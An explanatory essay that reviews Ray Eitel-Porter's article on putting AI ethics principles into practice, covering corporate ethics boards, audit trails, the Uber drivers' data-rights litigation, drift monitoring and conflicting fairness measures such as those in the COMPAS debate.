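# Ray Eitel-Porter's "Beyond the promise: implementing ethical AI": how a company can put AI ethics principles into practice

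## The article, its author and the problem it addresses

Ethical AI, also called responsible AI, is the practice of using artificial intelligence with good intentions and fair effects on employees, customers and society. In *Beyond the promise*, Ray Eitel-Porter (2020) set out how a company can turn that aim into working rules. The open-access article went online on 6 October 2020 and fills pages 73 to 80 of *AI and Ethics*, volume 1, issue 1. Reference lists date it to either 2020 or 2021.

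Eitel-Porter worked at Accenture, a consultancy that then had 513,000 employees and clients in more than 120 countries. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, in its profile *Ray Eitel-Porter*, says he was Accenture's global lead for Responsible AI and designed its internal AI compliance programme. The profile gives no dates for that post, so he may have had a different title in October 2020.

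Accenture had a commercial interest in the subject. The article carries the company's copyright notice, a legal disclaimer and a closing paragraph about its services, and some of the statistics come from Accenture's research. Eitel-Porter also advises companies to base their model reviews on catalogues of questions from consultancies, a service his employer could sell. This interest doesn't make the advice wrong, and someone who has built a compliance programme inside a very large firm probably knows things about sign-offs that an academic wouldn't. But a consultancy gains when its readers conclude that they need processes, tools and training, so readers have most reason to be careful with the claims about how big the problem is and how much companies gain from governance.

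### From principles to practice

By 2020 academic groups, trade unions and companies had all written principles for AI. A typical set commits the company to fairness, privacy and a few other values. But a data scientist building a credit-scoring model can't tell from the principle of fairness which groups to compare, how large a difference is acceptable, or who can delay the launch if the results are bad. The principles-to-practice gap is the difference between what a company has published and what its staff and systems do.

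Some direct evidence of this gap comes from a policy brief by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Researchers interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics, with a focus on private technology companies. Many companies had released principles, but relatively few had changed how they worked. Interviewees said that individuals championed ethics without institutional backing. Product teams rarely made it a priority, performance metrics discouraged it, and reorganisations kept disrupting the work. Twenty-five interviews can't show how common these problems are, and ethics staff are the people most likely to notice a lack of support for ethics. Still, the obstacles they described are specific, and most concern how a company is organised. *The Three Obstacles Slowing Responsible AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, similarly reports that few of the companies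 that publish principles define who is responsible for applying them. The problem has persisted. In 2025, Ball and Helliwell, writing in the same journal as Eitel-Porter, still described growing calls to move AI ethics from theory to practice.

Eitel-Porter's answer is AI governance, meaning the rules, roles, processes and tools an organisation uses to decide how its people may build and use AI, and to check that they comply. A company may have a code of conduct that asks for honesty, but it also requires a second signature on large payments and keeps the receipts. AI governance adds similar checks and records to a company's AI ethics principles. It is part of ordinary company management and overlaps with existing rules for data and computer systems.

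Eitel-Porter argues that principles are necessary but not sufficient. To have any effect, they need mandatory controls, along with tools that manage the process and leave an audit trail, a record that lets others check later what was done and who approved it. An ethics board oversees the controls, and training supports them. He also claims that the same controls make it easier for a business to run AI on a large scale. A company could accept that principles need enforcement and still doubt that enforcement will earn it money.

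### Three kinds of risk to a company

Eitel-Porter focuses on the harm companies cause unintentionally with AI, which he attributes to weak governance and sorts into three classes. He leaves out deliberate misuse, such as autonomous weapons and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), because people who intend harm have already discarded ethical norms. He also leaves out data security.

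The first class of risk, which he calls compliance and governance, is that of breaking rules on employment, data privacy, financial services or health and safety. His example is a recruiting tool that Amazon's machine-learning team trained mostly on men's CVs. The tool learned to favour male applicants, and Amazon stopped developing it. Selecting staff that way would breach anti-discrimination law, though he mentions no court or regulator that acted against Amazon.

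The second class is brand damage, which covers AI that offends people whether or not it breaks a law. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot built to learn from conversations on Twitter. Some users fed it racist and inflammatory language, which it repeated, and Microsoft shut it down the next day. The same year, Amazon drew criticism for first offering same-day delivery mainly in affluent, predominantly white areas of the United States. Amazon had apparently calculated, from the concentration of Prime members and the distance to warehouses, that the service would be unprofitable in areas with large ethnic minority populations.

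The delivery case is more instructive than Tay, which malfunctioned in public where anyone could see it. According to Eitel-Porter, the delivery algorithm may have done exactly what Amazon wanted, using inputs that did not mention race. Testing its accuracy would not have revealed a problem, so someone had to check who was missing from the resulting map.

The third class, third-party transparency, concerns tools that a company buys from a supplier and cannot explain. Eitel-Porter reports that Accenture saw one organisation use outside algorithms without understanding in detail how they worked, until an independent review found biases in them. He names neither the organisation nor the supplier, so readers can't check the story. The class is also a slightly odd fit, because he writes that the biases could have caused brand and compliance problems, which are harms he has already listed. An opaque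 tool is better understood as a cause of those harms, for which a company is responsible even if it didn't write the software.

In all three classes, Eitel-Porter measures harm mainly by the damage to the company. He presents the woman whose application the software marks down as a legal liability, and the neighbourhood without same-day delivery as bad publicity. This is a sensible way to persuade executives, the intended readers, but it gives little weight to harms that break no law and attract no attention. He partly makes up for this elsewhere in the article by asking whether a model could put people out of work or make their working day worse.

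### The Uber drivers' lawsuit

His example of harm to workers was a case still before the courts when he wrote. On 20 July 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a new British union, filed a complaint against Uber in Amsterdam, where the company has its international headquarters. Uber's algorithms used information about drivers' performance to allocate rides, and so partly determined what they earned. Meyer (2020) reported in *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber’s algorithms know* that the union accused Uber of withholding much of the personal data it held on drivers, including tags such as "negative attitude", and of failing to explain how its algorithms used the data. The union relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and asked for €10,000 for each day Uber failed to comply.

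Eitel-Porter picked out a further allegation that if Uber profiles its drivers and directs their work by algorithm, it arguably manages them, even though it had always maintained that they were self-employed. The union's two leaders, James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, were fighting Uber over employment status in a separate British case, which they won in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

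The data case initially went badly for the drivers. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam court of first instance agreed that drivers need no special reason to ask for their data, but it found the request for all of it too generic. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 summary, the court refused requests for the drivers' profiles and tags, passenger feedback reports, data on driving behaviour and information about the pricing system, among other things. It found some of these requests too imprecise and said others would have violated passengers' privacy. Uber had to hand over only anonymised data behind the ratings.

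On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned most of that. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, the judges held that Uber had wrongly rejected the drivers' requests and gave it one month to comply or face a penalty. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a note in a Dutch law journal, explained that the company must therefore disclose the factors behind a decision and, at an aggregate level, how much weight each carried. Uber had argued that it needed to protect trade secrets, but the court held that this did not justify withholding everything, since a partial explanation could still protect them.

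Metikoš calls the result a partial victory. The court rejected one driver's request and limited the right to an explanation to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A driver has a weaker claim if an employee makes the final decision, even when that decision is based mostly on an algorithm's output.

In late October 2020, after the article had appeared, drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud filed a companion case, which raised the question of how much human involvement counts as meaningful. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the appeal, Uber argued that a risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The judges found no evidence that these reviews were much more than a "purely symbolic act". Fountain Court, the London chambers of a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer, stressed that the decisions therefore counted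 as solely automated, so the drivers' GDPR rights applied in full. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the court found in October 2023 that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case over automated decisions, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and had permanently shut some out when the low ratings persisted. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the incidents happened between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has appealed, with no final judgment yet. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’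 rights* (2026) reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger. Uber told reporters that it now has humans review suspensions, lets drivers contest them, and no longer permanently deactivates accounts by automated means alone.

A collective action followed in September 2026, this time over pay, as Booth (2026) reported in *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*. The claimant, the Dutch foundation WIE International, alleges in its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, that Uber unlawfully lets an automated system set drivers' pay and allocate their rides. The foundation's economic consultants made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these figures.

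Later events have strengthened Eitel-Porter's example. Uber lost in 2023 largely because it would not explain its decisions and could not show that its reviewers had really examined them. An audit trail is meant to provide evidence of both the reasons for a decision and its review. But the case also shows that a company following his advice gets no protection from naming a person who approves whatever the system proposes.

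### Six pitfalls and five principles

Why do well-meaning companies end up in this position? Eitel-Porter lists six common pitfalls:

- Teams rush. A model seems to work, but people have cut corners to meet a deadline and left problems underneath.
- The people involved lack the technical understanding to use AI properly, which hampers the project from the start.
- Quality assurance misses faults, because the developers check their own work or the checker doesn't know what to look for.
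- Someone uses the model outside its original context, where factors that its programmers never considered can change the results.
- The company combines or collects more data than the model needs, which raises the risk of breaching privacy law.
- Employees notice a problem and keep quiet. He wants companies to give them a clear way to speak up, to act on what they report, and to protect them from repercussions.

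Eitel-Porter gives no figures for how often each pitfall occurs. His list also has no entry for unrepresentative training data, the cause of his own Amazon recruiting example. That problem would have to come under weak technical understanding or poor quality assurance. Rushing and silence would be familiar in any engineering firm, so ordinary management controls might help.

Companies had already written AI ethics principles to address these risks. Their lists differ, but Eitel-Porter finds that they generally share five principles, and he poses one or two questions about each.

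| Principle | What to ask |
| --- | --- |
| Fairness | Do any factors affect the results that shouldn't? Should different subgroups get similar outcomes, and do they? |
| Accountability | Who in the chain of command deals with an outcome that may be biased or wrong? |
| Transparency | Do we understand how the model works? |
| Explainability | Can we tell someone, without technical language, why the model gave this output? |
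| Privacy | Does the model guard against inferences that would breach someone's privacy? |

In the article, transparency means that the company itself understands the whole model, while explainability means that it can explain a single result to someone, such as a customer or a driver. A team may understand its model and still be unable to explain a particular result to that person.

The fairness questions show most clearly why he thinks principles fall short. Whether subgroups should get similar outcomes is a value judgement that the principle doesn't settle. Amazon could have considered that question when reviewing its delivery map and answered that it only promised fast delivery where delivery was profitable. Under the same principle, another company might have decided that leaving out minority neighbourhoods was unacceptable, whatever the effect on profit. Eitel-Porter calls principles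 on their own no more than a signpost, and the rest of his article concerns who in the company has to answer such questions, and when.

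## Setting up governance across a company

Eitel-Porter sets out numbered steps for a company to follow. The company chooses principles, sets up an ethics board, establishes a governance structure, trains its staff, has independent people challenge the arrangements, measures the results, and encourages dissent and diversity. The steps are numbered 1 to 8, but the online text skips Step 4 without explanation, so it describes only seven. By 2022 he was using a shorter scheme. According to Fortune (2022), he told a virtual event that Accenture worked with four "pillars": principles and governance, policies and controls, technology and platforms, and culture and training.

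### Principles that fit the company

A company can start from existing frameworks when it writes its AI principles. Eitel-Porter lists several, from Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics to a European Commission expert group's guidelines for trustworthy AI. Executives then decide what to keep by asking about the company's core values, its most serious ethical issues and its strategic goals. For example, a chemicals manufacturer that already organises its work around safety should include safety in its AI principles.

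Staff will probably take a rule more seriously if it resembles one they already follow. But basing AI principles on the company's brand is risky. For example, a retailer that prides itself on speed and low prices could write principles that fit those values but don't mention the neighbourhoods it doesn't deliver to.

Northeastern University's *Getting from Commitment to Content in AI and Data Ethics* (2021) calls stating values and principles "in many ways the easiest" part of the work. This step has failed if the principles would suit any company and nobody can name a project that changed because of them. *What is 'ethical AI' and how can companies achieve it?* (Hirsch and Turner, 2023) describes how this happens, drawing on interviews that their Ohio State University-based team held between late 2017 and early 2019 with 23 managers responsible for AI ethics at major companies. The managers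 had looked to published principles first, but found that ideas such as justice and autonomy were open to interpretation and could conflict. One manager tried to turn human rights principles into questions for developers but gave up after 34 pages.

The managers turned to procedures instead. The more helpful ones included appointing an ethics officer, forming an internal committee, giving data scientists checklists, seeking outside advice and carrying out impact assessments. Eitel-Porter's list is similar, and companies were trying these things before he published it, which supports his view that principles need procedures to put them into practice.

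The support is limited, though. Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Business Data Ethics*, the book on the whole project, report interviewing and surveying dozens of professionals at the leading edge of the field. Facebook partly funded the research with a gift, and five industry and policy groups sent the survey to their members. The answers therefore came largely from people already involved in such work. They show which procedures those people favoured, not whether the procedures prevented harm.

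### The ethics board

Eitel-Porter describes an ethics board made up of subject experts and ethics experts, who advise on and approve both the company's broad AI strategy and particular uses. "Approve" implies that the board can also refuse. He says its scope will vary with the company's size and aims, but he doesn't say who appoints its members, which projects must be submitted to it or whether the chief executive can overrule it.

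Accenture had already published more detailed advice in a report that Ronald Sandler and John Basl wrote for it. According to *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, the report proposed an advisory council at the top of the company to bring in outside views, and a review committee, led by a chief data or AI officer, to evaluate projects in progress. Splitting the work makes sense because outsiders can speak more freely and insiders know what the company is building.

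*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) gives the best description of such boards in practice. They interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight had a review board at their organisation, including all the interviewees from health and finance.

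| Sector | How members join | What the board reviews | How it decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | Volunteer | Models, according to risk | No power to decide |
| Technology | Volunteer | Documentation | No power to decide |
| Health | Volunteer | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Volunteer | Documentation | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Part of the job | Everything | Co-chairs decide |
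| Health | Volunteer | Work that developers ask it to review | No power to decide |
| Finance (two boards) | Part of the job | Everything, in more depth where risk is higher | Consensus |

Five of the eight boards could stop a model, so a veto is a realistic request. Approval can be slow. An interviewee in health said the full process could take more than a year for a tool used with electronic health records, while one in finance said low-risk models could get approval almost instantly and complex ones within two weeks to a month.

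Hadley and colleagues had a small sample, recruited partly through social media, referrals and a conference on fairness in computing, so it probably over-represents organisations that care about the subject. In the preprint, they called review boards "among the more impactful" approaches. In the abstract of the version published in *AI and Ethics* in September 2024, they dropped that claim and wrote that organisations use boards alongside other measures. The weaker wording suits the evidence better, because the study recorded what practitioners thought of their boards and did not compare the harm done by companies with and without one.

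A board is more likely to be working if it has changed or delayed a launch, and if product teams consult it before they promise customers a date. Regular meetings are weaker evidence, because a failing board can also meet every quarter and approve whatever it sees.

### Who decides: the case of car insurance

Eitel-Porter next wants the company to settle how people make and record decisions about responsible AI. A company that already has governance processes, such as a bank, should adapt them. Employees know those processes and will feel more comfortable using them to report concerns. The company also avoids duplicated work and competing sets of rules.

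Practitioners agree with him on this more than on anything else. Of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed, ten named integration with existing bodies or methods as important for success, while the next most common answers were each given by six. But a borrowed process may keep its old purpose. A bank's model-risk officers have long looked for errors that cost the bank money, and they may not notice a model that makes money by treating some applicants badly. If the new structure fails, the likely signs are that two committees give different answers or that each assumes the other has dealt with the matter.

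The structure also has to identify who makes trade-offs when the technically best choice isn't the ethically best one. Eitel-Porter's example is car insurance. Data show that women are less likely than men to be involved in accidents, but regulations may require an insurer to program its pricing model to ignore this.

Suppose an insurer with no running costs or profit covers 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Its model predicts average yearly claims of 400 per woman and 600 per man.

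| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected claims per customer | 400 | 600 |
| Price if the model uses sex | 400 | 600 |
| Single price | 500 | 500 |
| Effect of the single price | Each pays 100 more | Each pays 100 less |

The insurer expects to break even either way, because 2,000 customers paying 500 bring in 1,000,000, which equals the expected claims. The single price costs women as a group 100,000 and saves men the same amount. But the case for it doesn't depend on wanting to help men. Under sex-based pricing, a careful man pays 600 because other men crash, and he can't do anything about being a man.

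The single price can also make the insurer lose money. If 200 of the women leave because 500 is too much, the insurer collects 900,000 and expects claims of 920,000. It would have to charge about 511 to break even again, which might drive away more women. A ban that binds every insurer reduces this danger, since no competitor can offer women the old price of 400 on the basis of their sex.

The European Union has such a ban. In March 2011, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums, with effect from 21 December 2012. Eitel-Porter calls the example "fairly black and white", which is true of the direct use of sex. But under European Commission guidelines, insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex, such as engine size, if they affect risk in their own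 right. Someone at the insurer still has to decide whether a particular factor measures risk or mostly stands in for sex.

Eitel-Porter wants a tool to capture who made such a decision, when and why, in case a customer or regulator later challenges it. In this example, a useful record would contain:

- the name and role of the person who chose the single price, and of anyone who advised on it or objected;
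- the date, and the version of the pricing model they were looking at;
- the legal reason for excluding sex, and the reason for keeping or dropping each factor that correlates with it;
- the figures they had seen, including the 400, the 600 and the number of women they expected to leave;
- the options they rejected.

An entry reading "pricing committee, 3 March, fairness" would record who, when and why, but it would not help a woman asking why she pays 500. Partnership on AI's *Supporting Corporate Responsibilities with Emerging AI Technologies* adds that a company may also have to tell investors why it abandoned a project, which is another reason to write the explanation down.

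A company can have one person or a committee approve its algorithms. Four of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked at organisations where a single official could do this, and three of those organisations also had a board. The interviewees valued the speed and clear responsibility of having one person decide. They also worried that this person would know too little, have too much work or face a conflict of interest, and that approvals would stall when the person left. Having a board review algorithms and a named executive approve them would avoid most of these problems, as long as the executive has to explain in writing any decision to overrule the board.

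### Training, red teams and fire wardens

Next, the company finds out what its staff don't know and trains them in its policies, its tools for assessing risk and the basics of AI. In Eitel-Porter's approach, the content varies by role. Senior leaders learn why the subject matters, so that they can set an example. Middle managers learn how it affects their projects and which procedures apply. Data scientists learn that controlling for bias is complex and takes specialist skills.

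Few organisations seem to have tried this. Only one of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed said their organisation was developing such training. Ten thought it would be useful, but some of them expected it to be superficial or said staff would resist another course unless it was directly relevant to their jobs.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), the full study behind Stanford's policy brief, draws on interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours of observing talks, conferences and webinars. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the most serious cases may be missing.

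The ethics workers interviewed said product teams were mostly happy to help, but that they themselves struggled to get their recommendations carried out without backing from company leaders. If that is typical, a course that persuades engineers to care about ethics addresses the wrong problem, and the session for senior leaders matters most. A company should suspect that its training has failed if nobody has used the procedures it taught, even if everyone has completed it.

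Eitel-Porter wants people to test the governance by challenging it independently, and he suggests using red teams and fire wardens. Red teams come from cybersecurity, where friendly hackers attack a company's defences. His are data scientists who review algorithms and their results for bias and unintended consequences. (AI developers now more often use the term for people who try to provoke a model into harmful output.) Fire wardens are employees trained to follow a set protocol when they come across an AI problem. TechHQ's *Responsible AI takes more than good intentions* contrasts fire wardens with a police patrol passing down orders.

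The main choice is how much power to give the wardens. A real fire warden can empty a building, but Eitel-Porter's wardens only escalate the issue to someone else. Escalation may be enough for a biased report that an analyst reads once a month. It is much less adequate for a live system that keeps rejecting job applicants while the warden waits for a reply. A company could let wardens suspend such a system for a day or two.

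Both arrangements fail if nobody fixes the problems that people find. Ali and colleagues cite a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not carry out. An internal red team may do better or worse than an outside auditor, but its managers should at least count how many of its findings led to a change.

### Metrics and dissent

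Eitel-Porter expects business units to abandon the principles under daily pressure unless the company measures compliance. He also warns that too much measurement slows development. He names no metrics, so companies have to work out their own, which they have found hard so far.

Nearly all the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed struggled to define success for a board. Some organisations counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, one counted overdue findings, and one treated the absence of public failures as success. None had a clear threshold for doing well. Such counts are easy to misread, because a board that catches no problems this year may have better developers or reviewers who have stopped looking. The absence of scandals is an even worse measure, because Amazon's delivery map would have counted as a success until journalists drew attention to it.

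Better measures are the share of live models that someone has reviewed, the time taken to answer a concern, the number of launches that a review changed, and differences in error rates between groups of people. These can mislead too, but a manager who sees one of them change knows roughly where to look.

Metrics also affect the people doing the work. The Stanford interviewees complained that performance metrics discouraged attention to ethics. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees said that responsible-AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because they scored badly on measures of code and efficiency. So a company that sets metrics for its models but keeps judging its employees by the old ones will probably undo its own work.

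In his last step, Eitel-Porter says that employees must feel able to object when leaders fail or someone misjudges a risk, and that teams with varied backgrounds are better protected against unconscious bias. He cites a 2019 study by the AI Now Institute at New York University, which found that the AI field was overwhelmingly white and male and risked repeating historical biases. He also cites Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*, which reports that most offices are five degrees too cold for women because the formula for heating them assumed the metabolism of a 40-year-old man weighing 70 kg. This example shows the effect unrepresentative data can have. It seems plausible that a mixed team would have caught the error, but the example doesn't show this.

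In the Stanford study, Ali and colleagues found that workers took considerable personal risks when they raised ethical issues, and that the damage was worst for those from marginalised backgrounds. A company pursuing both aims could therefore hire people because they are likely to notice a harm, and then punish them for mentioning it. Outsiders may not learn that dissent has failed until someone leaves, as happened when Google parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two prominent AI ethics researchers.

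Telling managers to welcome criticism won't do much about this. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* recommends giving employees a way to raise concerns without going through their managers, if necessary in confidence through an ombudsperson. An ethics board could also receive these concerns and take them to the company's directors, but only if employees know it does this and trust it.

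### Ethics washing and the design of boards

Critics object that a company can set up a board, publish its members' names and gain a reputation for responsibility while carrying on as before. They call this ethics washing. Sociologists use the broader term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what its staff do, or between what its staff do and what the organisation achieves.

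This pattern is older than AI. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 literature review, describes a 1999 study of large American firms by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran. Most of the firms had ethics codes and policies, which are easy to adopt, but they varied widely in how far they put these into practice. Ruster also cites Bughin's 2024 study of large global firms, which found that extensive use of responsible AI in daily operations "remains rare".

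Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is the best-known failure. Google announced it in 2019 with eight members and a plan for four meetings a year. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and a third, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed it a week after the announcement. The council hardly had time to approve or refuse anything, so it is weaker evidence of ethics washing than critics sometimes suggest, but it does show how easily a company can abolish a body that exists only by its permission.

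Axon, which makes Tasers, is the more worrying case. In 2022, after its ethics board had worked for three years and published two annual reports, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned. The members appear to have taken their work seriously, but the company still bypassed them on the most important decision.

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe both failures, and the best reply to the objection is in their discussion of design. Whether a board is decoration depends largely on choices that a company can make in advance:

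- **Binding decisions.** A company can contract with a separate legal body and agree to follow its rulings. If it breaks the agreement it is liable for damages, though the board still can't force it to obey. Decisions by an internal board are very hard to make legally binding.
- **Appointment and removal.** A special committee can choose the first members, who then choose their successors. The company should not be able to remove anyone because of a decision they made.
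- **Money.** If the company pays the board directly, it can use the payments as leverage. Meta instead funds its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance.
- **Information.** Outside members depend on what the company tells them, so they need their own contacts among employees and several sources to compare.

When Schuett and his co-authors wrote their paper, Meta's board was the only one they knew of that could make decisions that bound its company. It could rule on posts on Facebook and Instagram, but it could not stop Meta from launching an algorithm. They expect many companies to oppose any board with binding power, mainly because it would reduce the company's own power. They present ethics boards as an extra layer of defence, and they don't test whether boards designed this way prevent more harm.

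It is easier to win support for a mix of internal and external governance. IMD's *Three key actions for COOs in the AI era* describes how the software company SAP combines internal governance with an external advisory board, which reviews high-risk uses and suggests changes to its AI ethics policy. But advice alone may not be enough. A commentary in Fortune (2022) urged chief executives to work out how their review boards would enforce decisions, and to hold top management accountable for the consequences of AI.

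Eitel-Porter's steps don't rule out ethics washing, because a company could follow all of them with a board that its executives are free to ignore. Executives will often be tempted to do so, since 13 of the 17 practitioners interviewed by Hadley and colleagues named the tension between responsible AI and profit as a challenge. All five boards in that study with the power to refuse were in health or finance, where regulators already expect firms to check their work. That fits Stanford HAI's view that regulation could give company leaders a reason to put ethics first and could protect employees who raise ethical concerns.

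## Checking one model from data selection to live use

A company's board, training and metrics matter only if they change what happens to particular models. Eitel-Porter divides a model's life into three stages: data selection and building, preparation for launch, and live use. The checks differ at each stage, as does the help software can give.

### Review questions and sign-off

While choosing data and building the model, the team answers a structured set of questions, and an independent reviewer signs off on the answers. Some questions are about the system itself, including whether it should exist and whether the technical approach makes sense. Others are about bias, such as whether the team has used the data appropriately and whether the model behaves fairly. The rest are about transparency, including whether the team has documented the data and can explain the model.

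One of the bias questions is whether the environment around the tool is a likely source of bias. Even a fair model can have unfair effects if staff follow its advice for some people and overrule it for others.

Eitel-Porter says companies that start from a consultancy's catalogue of questions should adapt them to their own situation. The catalogues also contain typical answers, which a team in a hurry can copy. Open-ended questions make copying harder. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes how outside auditors at the drug company AstraZeneca asked staff questions such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of using a yes/no checklist. One auditor said the really rich information came from follow-up questions.

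Software can send the documents to the reviewer and block the next stage until the reviewer signs, but it can't decide whether the system should exist. The reviewer should also talk to the team, because forms alone leave no room for follow-up questions. The reviewer shouldn't report to the manager who wants to launch the system.

### The audit trail and the phase gate

Before launch, the team completes the audit trail. Eitel-Porter's list includes the code, the answers to the review questions, the approvers' names and information about the training data. These records also let a new team run the model after its author has left.

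The model then has to pass a "hard phase gate", which means nobody can put it into production until it has passed the required checks and been independently reviewed. Eitel-Porter says Accenture applies these rules to the AI it uses internally, but he doesn't say how many models they have stopped. The gate has to be hard because a team under deadline pressure will otherwise launch first and promise to finish the checks later. Software can enforce it by blocking any launch that lacks a signature, but that doesn't ensure the signer reviewed the model carefully. People also have to choose the tests and the pass marks, and Eitel-Porter suggests neither.

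The audit trail also has a gap, because everything on Eitel-Porter's list describes the model as it stood at launch. An Uber driver who wants to know why the app suspended him needs a record of that decision, including the data behind it, the version of the model and the name of anyone who reviewed it. A company that makes decisions about individuals should therefore log each decision as well.

### Drift in a hospital

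Many companies already use software to monitor the technical performance of live models. It checks that certain measures stay within set limits, sometimes makes small adjustments, and alerts data scientists when something goes wrong. Eitel-Porter wants companies to use the same systems to detect bias that emerges through drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or the people it is used on.

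Eitel-Porter gives the example of a hospital with a diagnostic tool suited to a mostly young community. Many older people then move in, and the tool doesn't account for their needs. An automated alert notifies the maintenance team of the change in population.

Eitel-Porter gives no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose the tool finds 90% of cases of a disease in younger patients and 70% in older ones. The table shows how the tool's results per 1,000 cases change when the share of cases in older patients rises from 10% to 30%.

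| | 10% older | 30% older |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases in younger patients | 900 | 700 |
| Missed younger cases | 90 | 70 |
| Cases in older patients | 100 | 300 |
| Missed older cases | 30 | 90 |
| All missed cases | 120 | 160 |
| Overall detection | 88% | 84% |

The number of missed older cases triples, but overall detection falls by only four percentage points. If the hospital has set an alarm for overall detection below 80%, it would go off only once older patients made up more than half of all cases. At exactly half, the tool would miss 150 older cases per 1,000, and overall detection would still be 80%.

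Eitel-Porter's alert would do better because it responds to the change in the population rather than to overall accuracy. But someone has to decide in advance to track age, and the alert shows only that the patients have changed. Staff still have to find out whether the tool works for the new patients.

The tool in this example was already missing 30 of every 100 cases in older patients at launch, so drift didn't cause the fault. The ageing population only increased the number of people affected. A test at the phase gate that measured detection separately for younger and older patients would have caught the problem.

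Such a test needs enough older patients. With 100 older cases, the margin of error on the 70% figure is about nine points either way, so the gap between 70% and 90% is clear. With 20 cases, the margin is about 20 points, and the hospital couldn't be confident that there was a gap. A hospital in an area with few older people may have to get test cases from elsewhere.

Missed cases are also easier to measure before launch, when the hospital can test the tool on old cases with known diagnoses. In live use, the hospital learns that the tool missed a case only when someone diagnoses the patient another way, perhaps months later.

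### Can software represent fairness?

Eitel-Porter concludes that companies need ethical and technical frameworks that can be "unambiguously represented in software". The hospital test seems to support him, since a program can easily compare detection rates for two age groups. But a company might want to equalise other things too, and common measures of fairness can conflict.

The best-known case is COMPAS, a tool used in the American justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, because equally reliable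 ratings produce unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

The table applies those two rates to 1,000 people in each group. The tool's accuracy figures are invented. It flags two-thirds of the people who will reoffend, and two-thirds of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
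| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly flagged | 340 | 260 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Wrongly flagged | 170 | 130 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 35% | 21% |

The tool is equally reliable for both groups by two measures and much harsher on black defendants by a third. Chouldechova's formula shows why:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups but p differs, FPR must differ too. A developer can equalise FPR only by making PPV or FNR unequal.

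Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They wanted scores to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% reoffend. They also wanted reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

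If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (x = 0 and y = 1). This is true however the scores are produced, so human judges face the same conflict.

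Companies may be able to accept approximate fairness, though. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed each of the measures in Chouldechova's formula to differ by up to five points between groups. They found many combinations of error rates that met this standard when base rates differed by less than 20 points, as they do in the COMPAS data. They then looked for acceptable selections of people in five real datasets and often found them. Exceptions included a Ukrainian exam where the base rates were only 6.4 points apart. The search used outcomes that were already known, so it doesn't show that a developer could train a model to find a fair selection in advance.

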